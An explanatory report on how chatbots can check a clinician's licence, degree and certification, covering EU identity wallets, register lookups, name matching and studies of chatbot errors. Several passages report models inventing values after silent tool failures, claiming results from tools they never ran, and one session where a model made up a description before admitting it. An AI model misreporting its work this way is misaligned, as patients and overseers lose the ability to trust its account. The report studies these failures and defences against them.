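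Most EU countries will miss the 24 December 2026 deadline for digital identity wallets. In mid-September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted three countries that had delivered a wallet and 24 that would be late. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker run by the wallet vendor iGrant.io, listed three wallets in production and eight in public pilots on 26 October. The tracker covers 37 countries, ten of them outside the EU.

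On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) gave a bleaker account, citing a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, who said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the European Commission was still working on certification requirements. The accounts may differ over what counts as a wallet. For example, the tracker lists Denmark's app as "Live / Pending", but the app did not yet have full wallet functions in October.

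Security certification has been a problem all year. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes a draft in which the EU's cybersecurity agency found that no wallet had been certified as of early 2026 and said it expected no security standard by the end of the year.

Latvia now expects to launch in the first half of 2027. Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on 2 January with around 40 partners (Liang, 2026, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*). Leisegang warned in September that unsolved security problems could delay it (2026, *Das sind die Hürden zum Start der digitalen Brieftasche „d‑you“*), but on 23 November IT Finanzmagazin's *D-You* (2026) still gave the January date.

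### What EU law requires for qualifications

The European Union's 2024 regulation on digital identity calls a signed statement about a person an electronic attestation. It gives special standing to two kinds of issuer. One is a public body responsible for the official record, or "authentic source". The other is a qualified trust service provider, a supervised organisation that attests to facts in records kept by others.

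The regulation requires member states to let these providers verify certain attributes electronically against the official record when the user asks. These include educational and professional qualifications, titles and licences. The duty applies only where the official record is in the public sector, so a private university's degrees may fall outside it. States have until the wallet deadline to comply. The counts of launched wallets don't show how many states already let a provider check a diploma.

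Under the Commission's detailed rules of July 2025, reproduced in *EUDI Wallet*, the provider submits the person's identification data and the attribute to be checked, such as "licensed physician". The reply may contain only whether the attribute was verified and which body's record determined the result. This protects privacy, but a "no" comes without a reason, so the provider can't tell a false claim from a misspelt name. An amendment adopted in 2026 added rules for signing or sealing these replies, according to Europalov.

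Member states may allow access only to qualified providers acting for a legitimate user. A chatbot therefore probably could not use this route to answer a patient's question about a German doctor, however well the wallet worked.

An attestation from either kind of issuer must include its start and end dates, the issuer's signature or seal, and the place to check whether it is still valid. Revocation is permanent. If an issuer revoked a doctor's attestation because of a late licence renewal, the doctor would need a new attestation after renewing. W3C's status lists also allow a suspension that the issuer can lift.

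Under the July 2025 rules, issuers had to revoke an attestation at the holder's request, after a security failure, or when the law or their policy required it. The rules did not specifically mention a change in the underlying fact, such as a suspended licence. Attestations valid for 24 hours or less were exempt, presumably because they expire before revoking them would help much. The 2026 amendment updated the revocation rules, but anyone who relies on an attestation should still read the issuer's policy, which must be public.

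EU law is stricter than W3C's standard about who may vouch for what. A public body's signing certificate must identify the law that makes that body responsible for the record. Under the technical requirements for the EU Digital Identity Wallet, the verifier is to check that certificate against an official trusted list. A diploma mill can't get onto the list of public bodies just by creating a pair of cryptographic keys.

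Attestations from public bodies are valid across borders, but only as evidence. For example, Germany must accept a Latvian authority's attestation as genuine, but a Latvian doctor still needs permission to practise in Germany.

### What a valid signature leaves open

B University can use Verifiable Credentials as well as anyone else. It can create a key pair, sign a diploma for each customer and keep an accurate status list.

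| Credential | Signature | Status | Issuer on trusted list | The facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University B diploma with an altered name | Fails | Not reached | Not reached | A forgery |
| Diploma from B University | Passes | Passes | Fails | A sold degree |
| Diploma sold by a recognised school | Passes | Passes | Passes | A sold degree |
| Suspended licence, status list updated | Passes | Fails | Passes | No right to practise |
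| Suspended licence, status list out of date | Passes | Passes | Passes | No right to practise |

Only the trusted list stops B University. The list has to tie each public key to a particular institution, because otherwise the mill could enter "University B" as the issuer's name. It also has to specify what each issuer may certify, since a university that can vouch for degrees has no authority over medical licences.

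No list would have stopped the Florida nursing schools before investigators caught them, because the schools' own staff would have signed the diplomas. Signatures could even make such a fraud more convincing, since a hospital might take three passed checks as evidence that the diploma holder had attended classes. Once the fraud was discovered, though, an honest administrator or regulator with control of the status list could revoke thousands of diplomas at once, which nobody can do with paper diplomas.

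The other limit is that the holder has to present the credential. When a patient asks a chatbot about Dr A, Dr A isn't in the conversation to present one. Since using a wallet is voluntary, the lack of a signed credential isn't evidence against Dr A.

Holders also choose what to present. A doctor with a valid degree and a suspended licence can show only the degree, and is unlikely to volunteer a disciplinary order. Verifiers have to learn of suspensions and disciplinary orders from a register that the doctor doesn't control. Signed credentials work better when the clinician wants something from the verifier, such as a job, a place in an insurer's network or a profile on a booking site, because the verifier can then name the credentials it needs and refuse an application that leaves one out.

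## From a user's question to a register lookup and an answer

Without a signed credential from Dr A, a chatbot has to search the registers itself. Suppose a patient asks on 15 July 2026 whether Dr A is a licensed, board-certified cardiologist in Ohio who trained at University B. Dr A's Ohio licence lapsed five weeks earlier, but the Michigan licence is still active.

| Step | Input | Output for Dr A | Typical failure |
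|---|---|---|---|
| Split the question | The patient's sentence | Five facts: identity, Ohio licence, certification, degree, University B's accreditation | Missing the accreditation, which the patient assumes |
| Choose a register for each fact | The five facts | Ohio medical board, ABIM, the Clearinghouse, the federal accreditation database | Using the NPI registry for the licence because software can query it easily |
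| Build the query | A fact and a register | Dr A's name and the licence type, in the Ohio board's format | A valid query for the wrong state or person |
| Resolve the name to a record | The entries that the register returns | One entry, several candidates or nothing | Choosing a namesake, or missing Dr A's former name |
| Read the status and date | One entry | Ohio licence expired on 10 June 2026; checked on 15 July | Taking an active NPI for an active licence |
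| Write the answer | All the results | A reply on each fact, with its source and date | Claiming more than the entries show |

A language model is most useful for splitting the question and writing the answer. Choosing the register from a fixed table can be more reliable than using the model, because the right source for an Ohio medical licence is always the same.

A mistake in the query is dangerous because the register may return an accurate answer to it. If the system searches Michigan by mistake, it will find Dr A's active licence there. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested what happens after such a mistake. Once a model had written its first tool call, Gurram's software swapped one detail for a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London or one patient's identifier for another's. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the error rate rose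 from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs where every call in the altered run went through, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for a model to notice the mismatch and repeat the call correctly.

Those were older models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and they had no description of the tools' parameters, so a current system would probably do better. Even so, it is worth having software check that the state and surname in the returned entry match those in the question.

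### Finding the right Dr A

Entity resolution can fail by merging two people's records or by splitting one person's records. Merging could attribute another doctor's disciplinary record to Dr A, while splitting could hide a licence issued under a former name.

Much of the recent research concerns scientific authors, whose names cause the same trouble. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how merged records once made "Y. Wang" the most prolific author in science, with 11 papers a day.

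Transliteration makes more names look alike. Chinese names lose their distinguishing characters in Pinyin, the standard spelling in the Latin alphabet, so "Wang Wei" can stand for several different names. In 65,241 Chinese physics papers, She et al. counted 81,177 distinct names in characters but only 68,601 in Pinyin. Chinese also puts the family name first, so software that expects it last may search for a Dr Wei instead of a Dr Wang.

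Their method treats two papers under the same name as one person's work if the papers share a co-author, have similar affiliations or cover similar subjects, or if one cites the other. They tested it on 80 pairs that two people had labelled. All the pairs it merged were correct when it used Chinese characters, and 95.3% were correct with Pinyin. With either script, it found only about 80% of the pairs that belonged to one person. The sample is small, and the researchers chose half of it from pairs the method had already merged, so these rates may not hold for the whole collection. The pattern makes sense, though, because a method that merges cautiously will leave some people's papers separate.

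For clinicians, the equivalent clues are a middle name, a practice address, a specialty and a medical school. A patient's question may supply only one or two of these. Even a date of birth would not always identify the right person. *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system* describes a review of 1,173 pairs of patient records from two health centres, each pair with matching dates of birth. Some of the false matches paired people with similar common names, and others paired twins.

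Cook, Yao and Wang (2019), in *Facilitating accurate health provider directories using natural language processing*, come closest to Dr A's case. They matched Connecticut's licence lists to the federal NPI data by name, street and town. Their software found 6,849 of 7,177 nurse practitioners and dentists, or 95%, and 93% of its matches were correct. The failures had several causes:

- A dentist used a first name in one database and a middle name in the other.
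- Clinicians had changed their names after marriage or divorce, but the state's list often still had the old surname.
- Clinicians had moved, or had given different addresses to the two databases.
- The software searched only within the expected specialty. It missed an oral surgeon whom the federal data listed as a physician, and a nurse practitioner listed only as a social worker.

If a search for Dr A finds nothing, the system should therefore try again without the specialty, and then with any former names.

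Spelling matters especially when looking up doctors because their surnames are so varied. *A Fuzzy-Match Search Engine for Physician Directories* reports that 9,028 surnames cover 70% of the US population, while covering 70% of physicians takes 40,014. Rare names are less likely to be shared by two doctors but easier to misspell. The researchers checked the doctor-search pages of ten leading medical groups, and none tolerated a misspelt name. A system can search for close spellings itself, but it should treat the results as candidates until another detail matches.

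A doctor with licences in several states has a different licence number in each but only one NPI. The system can use the NPI record to find the licence numbers that Dr A reported for Ohio and Michigan, then look up each number with the board that issued it. It should also compare the names, because Dr A may have mistyped a number. For very common names, the registry's limit of 1,200 results may exclude the right person. The National Library of Medicine's *API for NPI (National Provider Identifier) Records* gives a limit of 7,500 for the library's own interface to NPI records.

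### Letting a model compare the candidates

Language models distinguish people much better when given their records. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested four families of models on 2,925 questions about which scientist fitted a description. With only the candidates' names, the models' error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. With profiles of the candidates, the highest error rate was 3.4%, and six of the eight model settings made no errors.

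Real records can be harder to tell apart. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet judged whether each of 372 borderline pairs of author names belonged to one person. The models agreed on only 42% of the pairs, including those where both answered "unsure". Both were confident of a match for seven pairs, and six of those were right. The seventh was two researchers named Kim with different given names, whose shared co-authors misled both models. Two cardiologists with the same surname at the same hospital could cause the same mistake, and asking a second model might not catch it.

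Comparing two databases can expose errors in either one. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation* that two large databases of papers disagreed about the author in roughly 10% of cases. They asked models to spot papers assigned to the wrong author and scored the models on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On one of their two datasets, GPT-5 scored 62, Gemini 3 Pro 76 and a smaller model trained for the task 82. In another test on the same data, using only the outside database scored 49, using only the original database scored 64, and using both scored 66.

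This kind of comparison can help establish which person is Dr A, because no single register is enough to identify them, but it should not decide whether the licence is current. If the Ohio board lists the licence as expired, then it is expired, even if three other directories list Dr A as practising.

A reasonable rule is to accept an entry only if it matches the name and at least one other detail, it contradicts nothing in the question, and no other entry matches equally well. Otherwise the system should ask the patient. The guide to the *NPI Registry Connector* for Claude takes this approach to a search for a Dr Jennifer Smith in Chicago. If several people match, Claude lists them all and lets the user choose.

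### Five results and how to word them

A lookup can produce five kinds of result, and each calls for a different reply.

| Result | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Match | "The Ohio medical board lists Dr A's licence as active. I checked today, 15 July 2026." |
| Several candidates | "The board lists three doctors with this name. Do you know which city Dr A works in, or a middle name?" |
| No match | "I found no Ohio licence under this name. Dr A may still have one under another name or spelling. The practice can give you the licence number." |
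| Expired or restricted | "The board lists Dr A's licence as expired on 10 June 2026. The entry doesn't give a reason, and a late renewal is one possibility." |
| Register unavailable | "I couldn't reach the board's directory, so I haven't checked the licence. You can try the directory yourself or ask me again later." |

If a licence is restricted, the reply should quote the board's wording of the restriction, because a paraphrase could easily make it sound milder or more serious than it is.

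The most tempting mistake is to answer as if an unavailable register had returned a result. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash questions it could answer only with a tool, and made the tool return nothing usable. When the tool reported an error, the model never made up a value or a false excuse. When the tool reported "ok" but returned a redacted value, the model did one or the other in 45.3% of replies. Across all eight types of failure, the rate was 14.1%.

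Adding one instruction cut that rate to 0.87%. The instruction told the model to begin its reply with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, and explained when to use FAILED. When it was added to the standard prompts of three agent frameworks, the rates were between 3.6% and 6.1%. The experiment used simulated tools, and another Gemini model judged the replies, but the instruction is simple enough to adopt anyway.

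The software connecting to a register should also return an explicit error when a failure looks like a success. For example, a board's website might return a maintenance page with a success code. An empty result from a working register, by contrast, means "no match". A developer could extend the status line to cover all five results, though Sethi and colleagues tested only two labels.

The wording of the tool's output also matters. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared misleading and clear descriptions of the same tool results. With clear wording, models made far fewer unsupported claims about how much the tool had searched, whether the results were complete and how certain they were. Models that checked the answers were also misled by the bad wording. For an empty search, "No entry under this exact spelling in Ohio; other states not searched" is therefore much less likely to mislead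 the model than "No licence".

### How often "no match" is a false alarm

Suppose a system checks 1,000 licence claims, of which 900 are true. It finds the right entry for 95% of the true claims and wrongly matches 2% of the false ones to an entry.

| | Match | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| False claims | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Total | 857 | 143 | 1,000 |

Of the 857 claims with a match, 855 (about 99.8%) are true. Of the 143 with no match, 45 (about 31%) are true. A failed search therefore lowers the chance that a claim is true from 90% to about 31%. That is a good reason to search again, but a chatbot that called all 143 people unlicensed would be wrong about 45 of them.

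In general, if p is the share of claims that are true, r the share of true claims that the lookup finds, and f the share of false claims that it wrongly matches, then:

chance that a claim with no match is true = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | True if matched | True if not matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 31% |
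| Only 50% of claims are true | 97.9% | 5% |
| 99% of claims are true | More than 99.9% | 83% |
| The lookup finds only 80% of true claims | 99.7% | 65% |
| The lookup wrongly matches 20% of false claims | 97.7% | 36% |

The share of true claims depends on where they come from. Most people who work as doctors in established hospitals presumably have licences, so 99% may be too low for them, and a failed search would usually mean that the search missed a real licence. Licence numbers that a model wrote from memory are much less likely to be right, so "no match" is strong evidence against them.

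The 95% comes from Cook and colleagues, who had addresses to work with, and a patient's question may not include one. The 2% is an assumption, probably too low for a common name. The calculation also assumes that any match found for a true claim is the right person. In the Connecticut study 7% of matches were wrong, and a wrong match could give Dr A a stranger's licence status.

Searching again under former names and close spellings helps. If the second search found 27 of the 45 missed licences and wrongly matched two more false claims, 114 claims would remain unmatched, of which 18, or about 16%, would be true. But more searches won't help if the register doesn't cover the person's profession. A nurse's claim with no match in a register of physicians is still about 90% likely to be true.

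### Real sources that don't establish the claim

An answer can cite a genuine, relevant source and still be wrong. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper on legal AI, gives the example of someone who loses a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A chatbot says yes and cites a real rule that sets a 30-day deadline. But the next part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

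They argue that a legal claim needs a source that exists, supports the claim, applies to the case, is current and has the authority that the answer gives it. The same conditions work well for credentials. Here are five real sources that a chatbot might cite on 15 July for the claim that Dr A has a current Ohio licence:

| Source | Why it doesn't establish the claim |
|---|---|
| NPI record with an Ohio licence number | It contains nothing about the licence's status |
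| Michigan's register, which lists an active licence | It covers the wrong state |
| ABIM's page, which lists Dr A as certified | It suggests at most that Dr A has an active licence somewhere |
| A January copy of Ohio's register, which lists the licence as active | It is out of date |
| Ohio's directory on 15 July | It contradicts the claim |

A check that only asked whether the link worked and the page named Dr A would accept all five.

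Taranukhin and Shwartz also assess what a system does when its sources fall short. It can narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn the user, correct a false assumption, abstain, or combine these. In a pilot, they wrote three answers to each of six legal questions and labelled them. They marked blanket refusals as failures because each withheld useful information that the system could have supported. Since they wrote the answers themselves, the pilot can't show how often real systems make these mistakes.

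Checking credentials this way should take much less time than checking legal questions, because a short table can specify which register settles which fact and a program can apply it. One estimate for a legal question is 10 to 20 minutes for a first pass, plus up to 40 minutes of expert review if it is difficult. The objection that checking every claim takes too long is therefore weaker for credentials.

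### Blocking numbers that no tool returned

Ordinary software can catch an invented licence number before the patient sees it:

1. It saves the output of every tool call, along with the query and the time.
2. It finds everything in the draft answer that has the form of a licence number.
3. It removes spaces and punctuation and looks for the same number in the saved outputs.
4. If the number isn't there, it blocks the draft or has the model rewrite it.

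This is much stronger than a format check. It blocks an invented number even if the number belongs to a real doctor, unless that doctor's entry was among the results. The software needs an exception for a number the patient typed, so the chatbot can reply that it found no such licence.

A rule that rejects answers containing numbers absent from the tools' output should apply only to licence numbers and similar identifiers. Gurram tested a monitor that applied such a rule to every number. Without the monitor, GPT-4o-mini got 56% of all tasks wrong, but only 24% of the 62 tasks that the rule blocked. Blocking the same number of answers at random would have caught more errors, partly because the rule also flagged list numbering and parts of dates.

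A number can also come from the tool's output but belong to the wrong person. If the Ohio search returns three doctors, the check will accept any of their three licence numbers as Dr A's. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers had this kind of error, in that they existed in the agents' files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these.

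Their own checker also tested whether the surrounding text pointed to the right result. Human reviewers could trace 78 of the 85 claims it approved, but it approved only about a quarter of all the claims. Reviewers could also trace most of the claims it did not approve, 57% in one sample and 72% in another. As with a failed register search, a claim that was not verified was not necessarily false.

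For Dr A, the software should require the name, state, licence number, status and date to come from the same entry. Several recent systems keep records of this kind:

- *NumTrace* (2026), an audit method for financial reports, records the exact passage behind each number, along with the company and period it describes.
- *TRACER* (2026) requires every sentence to have a supporting quotation that matches a tool's output character for character.
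- *PEN-STACK* (2026), a system for planning changes to genomes, copies every quantity it reports from a validated tool call.

The safest design for licence details is for software to copy the number, status and date from the register entry while the model writes the explanation. But copying preserves the register's mistakes, such as the Social Security numbers in the federal directory's licence field.

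### Reports of checks that never happened

A chatbot may also tell the patient that it checked the Ohio register when it did not. Gurram found that models reported results from tools they had never run in 0% to 42.5% of test runs, depending on the model. The main cause was that the surrounding software accepted final answers without running the tool requests that models often wrote alongside them. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs under this setup and in 93.5% when it used its built-in tool-call format.

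Newer models can still describe things they have not checked. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) records a September 2026 session in which Claude Fable 5 described what a program did without checking it and mixed this description with accurate figures from real files. The user noticed no difference in tone between the true and invented parts. After the user challenged inconsistencies and checked the source documents, the model admitted that it had made the description up. One session does not show how often this happens.

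The safest source for "I checked today" is therefore the software's log. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes having the software sign a receipt for every tool call, using a secret key the model can't access. The receipt records the tool, the time, the number of results and coded fingerprints of the query and output. If the model mentions a search that has no receipt, the missing receipt shows that the search didn't happen.

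In a test with 1,800 scenarios, the system caught 94.2% of references to invented tool calls and 91.3% of cases in which the model reported finding nothing although the tool had returned results. For Dr A, the second kind of error would be a false "no match". The system took less than 15 milliseconds per response. However, Basu had planted the errors, and natural ones may be harder to catch. A receipt also can't show that the system searched the right state or chose the right Dr A.

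With the lookups done and the checks passed, the patient might receive this reply on 15 July:

"Dr A's Ohio licence expired on 10 June 2026, and the state medical board doesn't list a renewal as of today. Dr A is certified in cardiology by the American Board of Internal Medicine. University B is currently accredited. I couldn't confirm that Dr A graduated from there, because I don't have access to degree records. Before you book, you could ask the practice whether Dr A has renewed the licence, and check the board's directory again."

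## What search and lookup tools do to error rates

The patient who asked about Dr A already had a name to check, but other patients ask a chatbot to suggest a clinician. Several research teams have tested how well chatbots do this, and their tests come closest to measuring how often chatbots get facts about individual clinicians wrong.

### Asking a chatbot to recommend a doctor

Oca, Meller and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Inaccuracy in AI Chatbot Ophthalmologist Recommendations*, asked ChatGPT 3.5, Bing Chat and Google Bard for four good ophthalmologists in each of the 20 largest US cities. They counted a suggestion as inaccurate if the person was not an ophthalmologist or did not work within a 2.5-hour drive of the city. Even by this generous standard, 67.5% of Bing Chat's 80 suggestions were inaccurate, as were 73.8% of ChatGPT's and 97.5% of Bard's. (The paper's abstract gives 62.5%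 for Bard, but its table shows 78 inaccurate suggestions out of 80. The 62.5% is the share of Bard's suggestions who were ophthalmologists, nearly all of them in the wrong place.)

Only 14 of the 240 suggested people did not exist. Most of the other errors involved real people who worked in another city or another field, and nine had died. When the researchers asked Bard for its reasons, it cited certification by the American Board of Ophthalmology, although five of the people it suggested were not clinicians and six did not exist. A request for a name can therefore also produce a false credential claim.

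Later that month Parikh, Oca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Recommendations for Oculoplastic Surgeons*, asked the same chatbots about the same cities. Oculoplastic surgeons operate on the eyelids and the area around the eye. Three wordings of the request produced 672 suggestions. The researchers excluded 133 of them (19.8%), mostly because the surgeon worked in another city (87) or did not exist (34). The rest included doctors who had lost their licences, which a state board's register would show.

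Search seems to have helped here. The free ChatGPT 3.5 answered from memory at the time, while Bing Chat searched the web and Bard could draw on Google's search results. Parikh and colleagues excluded 38.3% of ChatGPT's suggestions, 15.7% of Bard's and 4.6% of Bing Chat's. But the three products also used different models, and the two with web access did much worse in the earlier test. In that test, Bing Chat named an ophthalmologist in the wrong place 36 times out of 80, and Bard did so 48 times out of 80. In the oculoplastic test, only 1 of Bing Chat's 173 suggestions and 30 of Bard's 293 were in the wrong city. The tests differed in specialty, wording and judging rules, so neither gives a reliable accuracy rate for these products.

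The wording of the request also affected which doctors came up. After the exclusions, 73.4% of the individual doctors were oculoplastic specialists when the request named the specialty, compared with 46.6% when it asked for "a doctor who does eyelid lifts". The lower figure doesn't only reflect mistakes, because general plastic surgeons also do eyelid lifts.

Two later tests used newer chatbots. In the first, researchers asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for a knee-replacement surgeon in New York, Chicago, Trumbull (Connecticut) and Lynchburg (Virginia). The researchers judged 49 of the 74 recommendations (66%) appropriate, meaning that the surgeon routinely replaced knees and still practised in the area. Of the other 25, 13 were people who did not do the operation, six were surgeons who worked elsewhere and six were invented names.

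Gazan, Emrich and colleagues, largely the same team as before, describe the second test in *Can Artificial Intelligence Direct Patients Towards a Complaint-Specific Provider?* They gave the chatbots three complaints (back pain, a shoulder injury and numb fingers) and asked which doctor to see in Trumbull or Lynchburg.

| Chatbot | Appropriate knee surgeons | Correct contact details for them | Appropriate doctors for the three complaints | Correct telephone numbers for them |
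|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14 of 19 (74%) | 13 of 19 (68%) | 17 of 17 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Gemini | 26 of 30 (87%) | 2 of 30 (7%) | 9 of 21 (43%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| DeepSeek | 9 of 25 (36%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |

In the first test, Gemini was the most accurate on names and the least accurate on contact details, but in the second it was the most accurate on telephone numbers. Samples this small can easily produce such reversals. The 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 95% for Gemini's 26 out of 30 and about 51% to 88% for ChatGPT's 14 out of 19, so the test can't show which was better at finding knee surgeons. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 74 recommendations came from about a dozen conversations. If a chatbot relies on one outdated web page, several of its recommendations in that city may be wrong for the same reason.

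The city made a bigger difference than most choices of chatbot. All 24 recommendations in New York were appropriate, compared with 25 of the 50 in the other three cities. This may be because New York surgeons appear on more web pages, but that would not easily explain why only 9 of the 14 recommendations in Chicago were appropriate.

Neither test recorded which answers used a web search. The chatbots in the knee-surgeon test named hospital websites and review sites as their sources, but a model can name a plausible source without opening it. The results therefore can't separate the effect of search from everything else that changed between 2023 and the later tests.

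Across all four tests, the share of invented names stayed between 5% and 10%, and most of the errors involved real people. Software that checked only whether a doctor exists would therefore miss most bad recommendations. Checking a state board's register could catch invented names and revoked licences, but it won't show whether a licensed orthopaedic surgeon still replaces knees.

### Models with and without search

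Google's FACTS benchmarks measure how accurately models answer factual questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory and another 1,884 that they may answer using a search engine, with every model given the same one. Some of the search questions resemble a register lookup. In one, the model is given a drug's database identifier and must find the month in 2017 when European regulators granted the drug a particular status.

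| Model | Memory set: correct | Memory set: wrong | Search set: correct | Search set: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 34.9% | 63.9% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 77.7% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 9.6% |

The models declined to answer the remaining questions. The "wrong" columns show the total minus correct and declined answers, so they may include a few answers that the automated grader couldn't classify. Scores have since risen, and in March 2026 The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader on both sets, with 78.9% from memory and 85.6% with search.

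All five models did better on the search set, but the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of search, because the two sets contain different questions. Google's researchers also filtered each set for difficulty in a different way. They kept a memory question only if five openly available models had all got it wrong, and they dropped any search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

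The second filter allows a rough comparison on the same questions, because it kept only those that Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed to answer correctly from memory. With search, the model answered 60.0% of them correctly. This overstates the benefit, because the model would probably get some of them right from memory on a second attempt. Older Gemini models improved less, scoring 30% without search and 38% with it on an early version of one group of questions, which required two steps of research. The gain from search evidently ranges from modest to very large, depending on the model and the questions.

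GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the memory questions and 22.5% of the search questions. Its share of correct answers was 52 percentage points higher on the search set, but its share of wrong answers was only 7 points lower. A search tool may therefore help a cautious model mainly by letting it answer questions it would otherwise decline.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, giving two models the same opening questions with and without web search. Each conversation had three turns, with another model writing the follow-up questions, and the tested models had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge looked up the sources and counted a claim as a hallucination if the citation was wrong or the source didn't support the claim. For programming questions, which rarely have sources to cite, the judge checked whether the response used software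 packages or functions that don't exist.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

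Search halved the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 and cut that of GPT-5.2 Thinking by more than a quarter. The rate rose in two cases, by 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal cases and by 3.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming. These increases show that search doesn't always remove errors, but they are weak evidence that it adds them, because each legal figure is based on up to 1,500 claims and each programming figure on 600 responses, and differences of this size could be chance.

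The rates are high partly because the questions are hard, and some of the remaining errors may be mistakes by the judge. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge's verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched those of human reviewers 87.9% of the time, while the two reviewers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

Search does much better on short, well-documented facts. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 Thinking with web search on SimpleQA, which is close to the ceiling because about 3% of the test's own answers are wrong. SimpleQA's questions cover facts that its authors could document online. A nurse's licence number is also a short fact with one correct answer, but it may be available only through the state board's search form.

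### Why errors survive a search

Search greatly reduces citations to things that don't exist. On the research questions in HalluHard, it cut the share of claims with a wrong citation from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. It was less good at ensuring that the source supported the claim. The share of claims without that support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT. In an answer about Dr A, this error would be citing Dr A's real hospital page for a fellowship that the page doesn't mention.

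One reason was that many of the papers were PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results. Registers can be similarly hard to reach. Many boards show a licence record only after somebody enters a name in a form, so a general search engine may not have indexed the page. A model limited to web search would then have to rely on hospital biographies and commercial directories, even though the board's record is free to view.

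Search results often include only a short extract from each page. Fan and colleagues criticise an earlier automated fact-checker for relying on such extracts, because it can reject a true claim or accept a false one when the relevant passage is further down the page. An extract with Dr A's name and Ohio licence number could easily leave out the word "expired".

The model can also mishandle what it has found. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, studied six research agents, which plan a series of searches, read the results and write a report. They checked the agents' claims against the pages the agents had retrieved:

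- Between 10% and 15% of claims, depending on the agent, had no support in anything it had retrieved.
- A further 7% to 21% had support in the retrieved pages, but the agent cited a different page.
- All six agents passed over some relevant material that they had retrieved.
- The five agents that could be assessed on this point ignored between 4% and 28% of the separate requirements in users' requests.

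These rates come from 100 tasks that the researchers chose because other agents had often failed on them, so everyday rates are probably lower. The last error matters especially for licences. In one of the paper's examples, an agent asked to find a job ignores the word "full-time". An agent that ignored "in Ohio" could likewise cite Dr A's Michigan licence.

Even a model that receives the right document may add something the document doesn't support. Another part of the FACTS suite gives models a document and asks for a long answer based only on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 74.2% of its answers passing, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5 and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. A register entry is far shorter than most of these documents, and a reply about one licence needs only a few sentences, so the failure rate should be lower.

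Errors can also persist through a conversation. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from a model's first reply reappeared in later ones. A patient who asks for a surgeon, then for the surgeon's qualifications and finally for a telephone number may get three answers about the same nonexistent person. Checking the register before the second answer could prevent this, provided the model corrects itself when the search finds no match.

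Search could create new errors too. Without search, a model with no information about Dr A might decline to answer, but with search, it might repeat outdated details from a two-year-old directory page. It may also find a page about another doctor with the same name and add that doctor's details to Dr A's. None of these benchmarks measures how often these errors happen with clinicians.

A related HalluHard experiment suggests that obscure real people are a greater problem than invented ones. Without search, models were more likely to decline questions about made-up artworks and research papers than about real but little-known ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a little-known item leaves some trace in the training text, enough to prompt a guess. Most clinicians are probably in this position, mentioned on a few web pages that don't show whether their licences are current.

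### Who wrote the page

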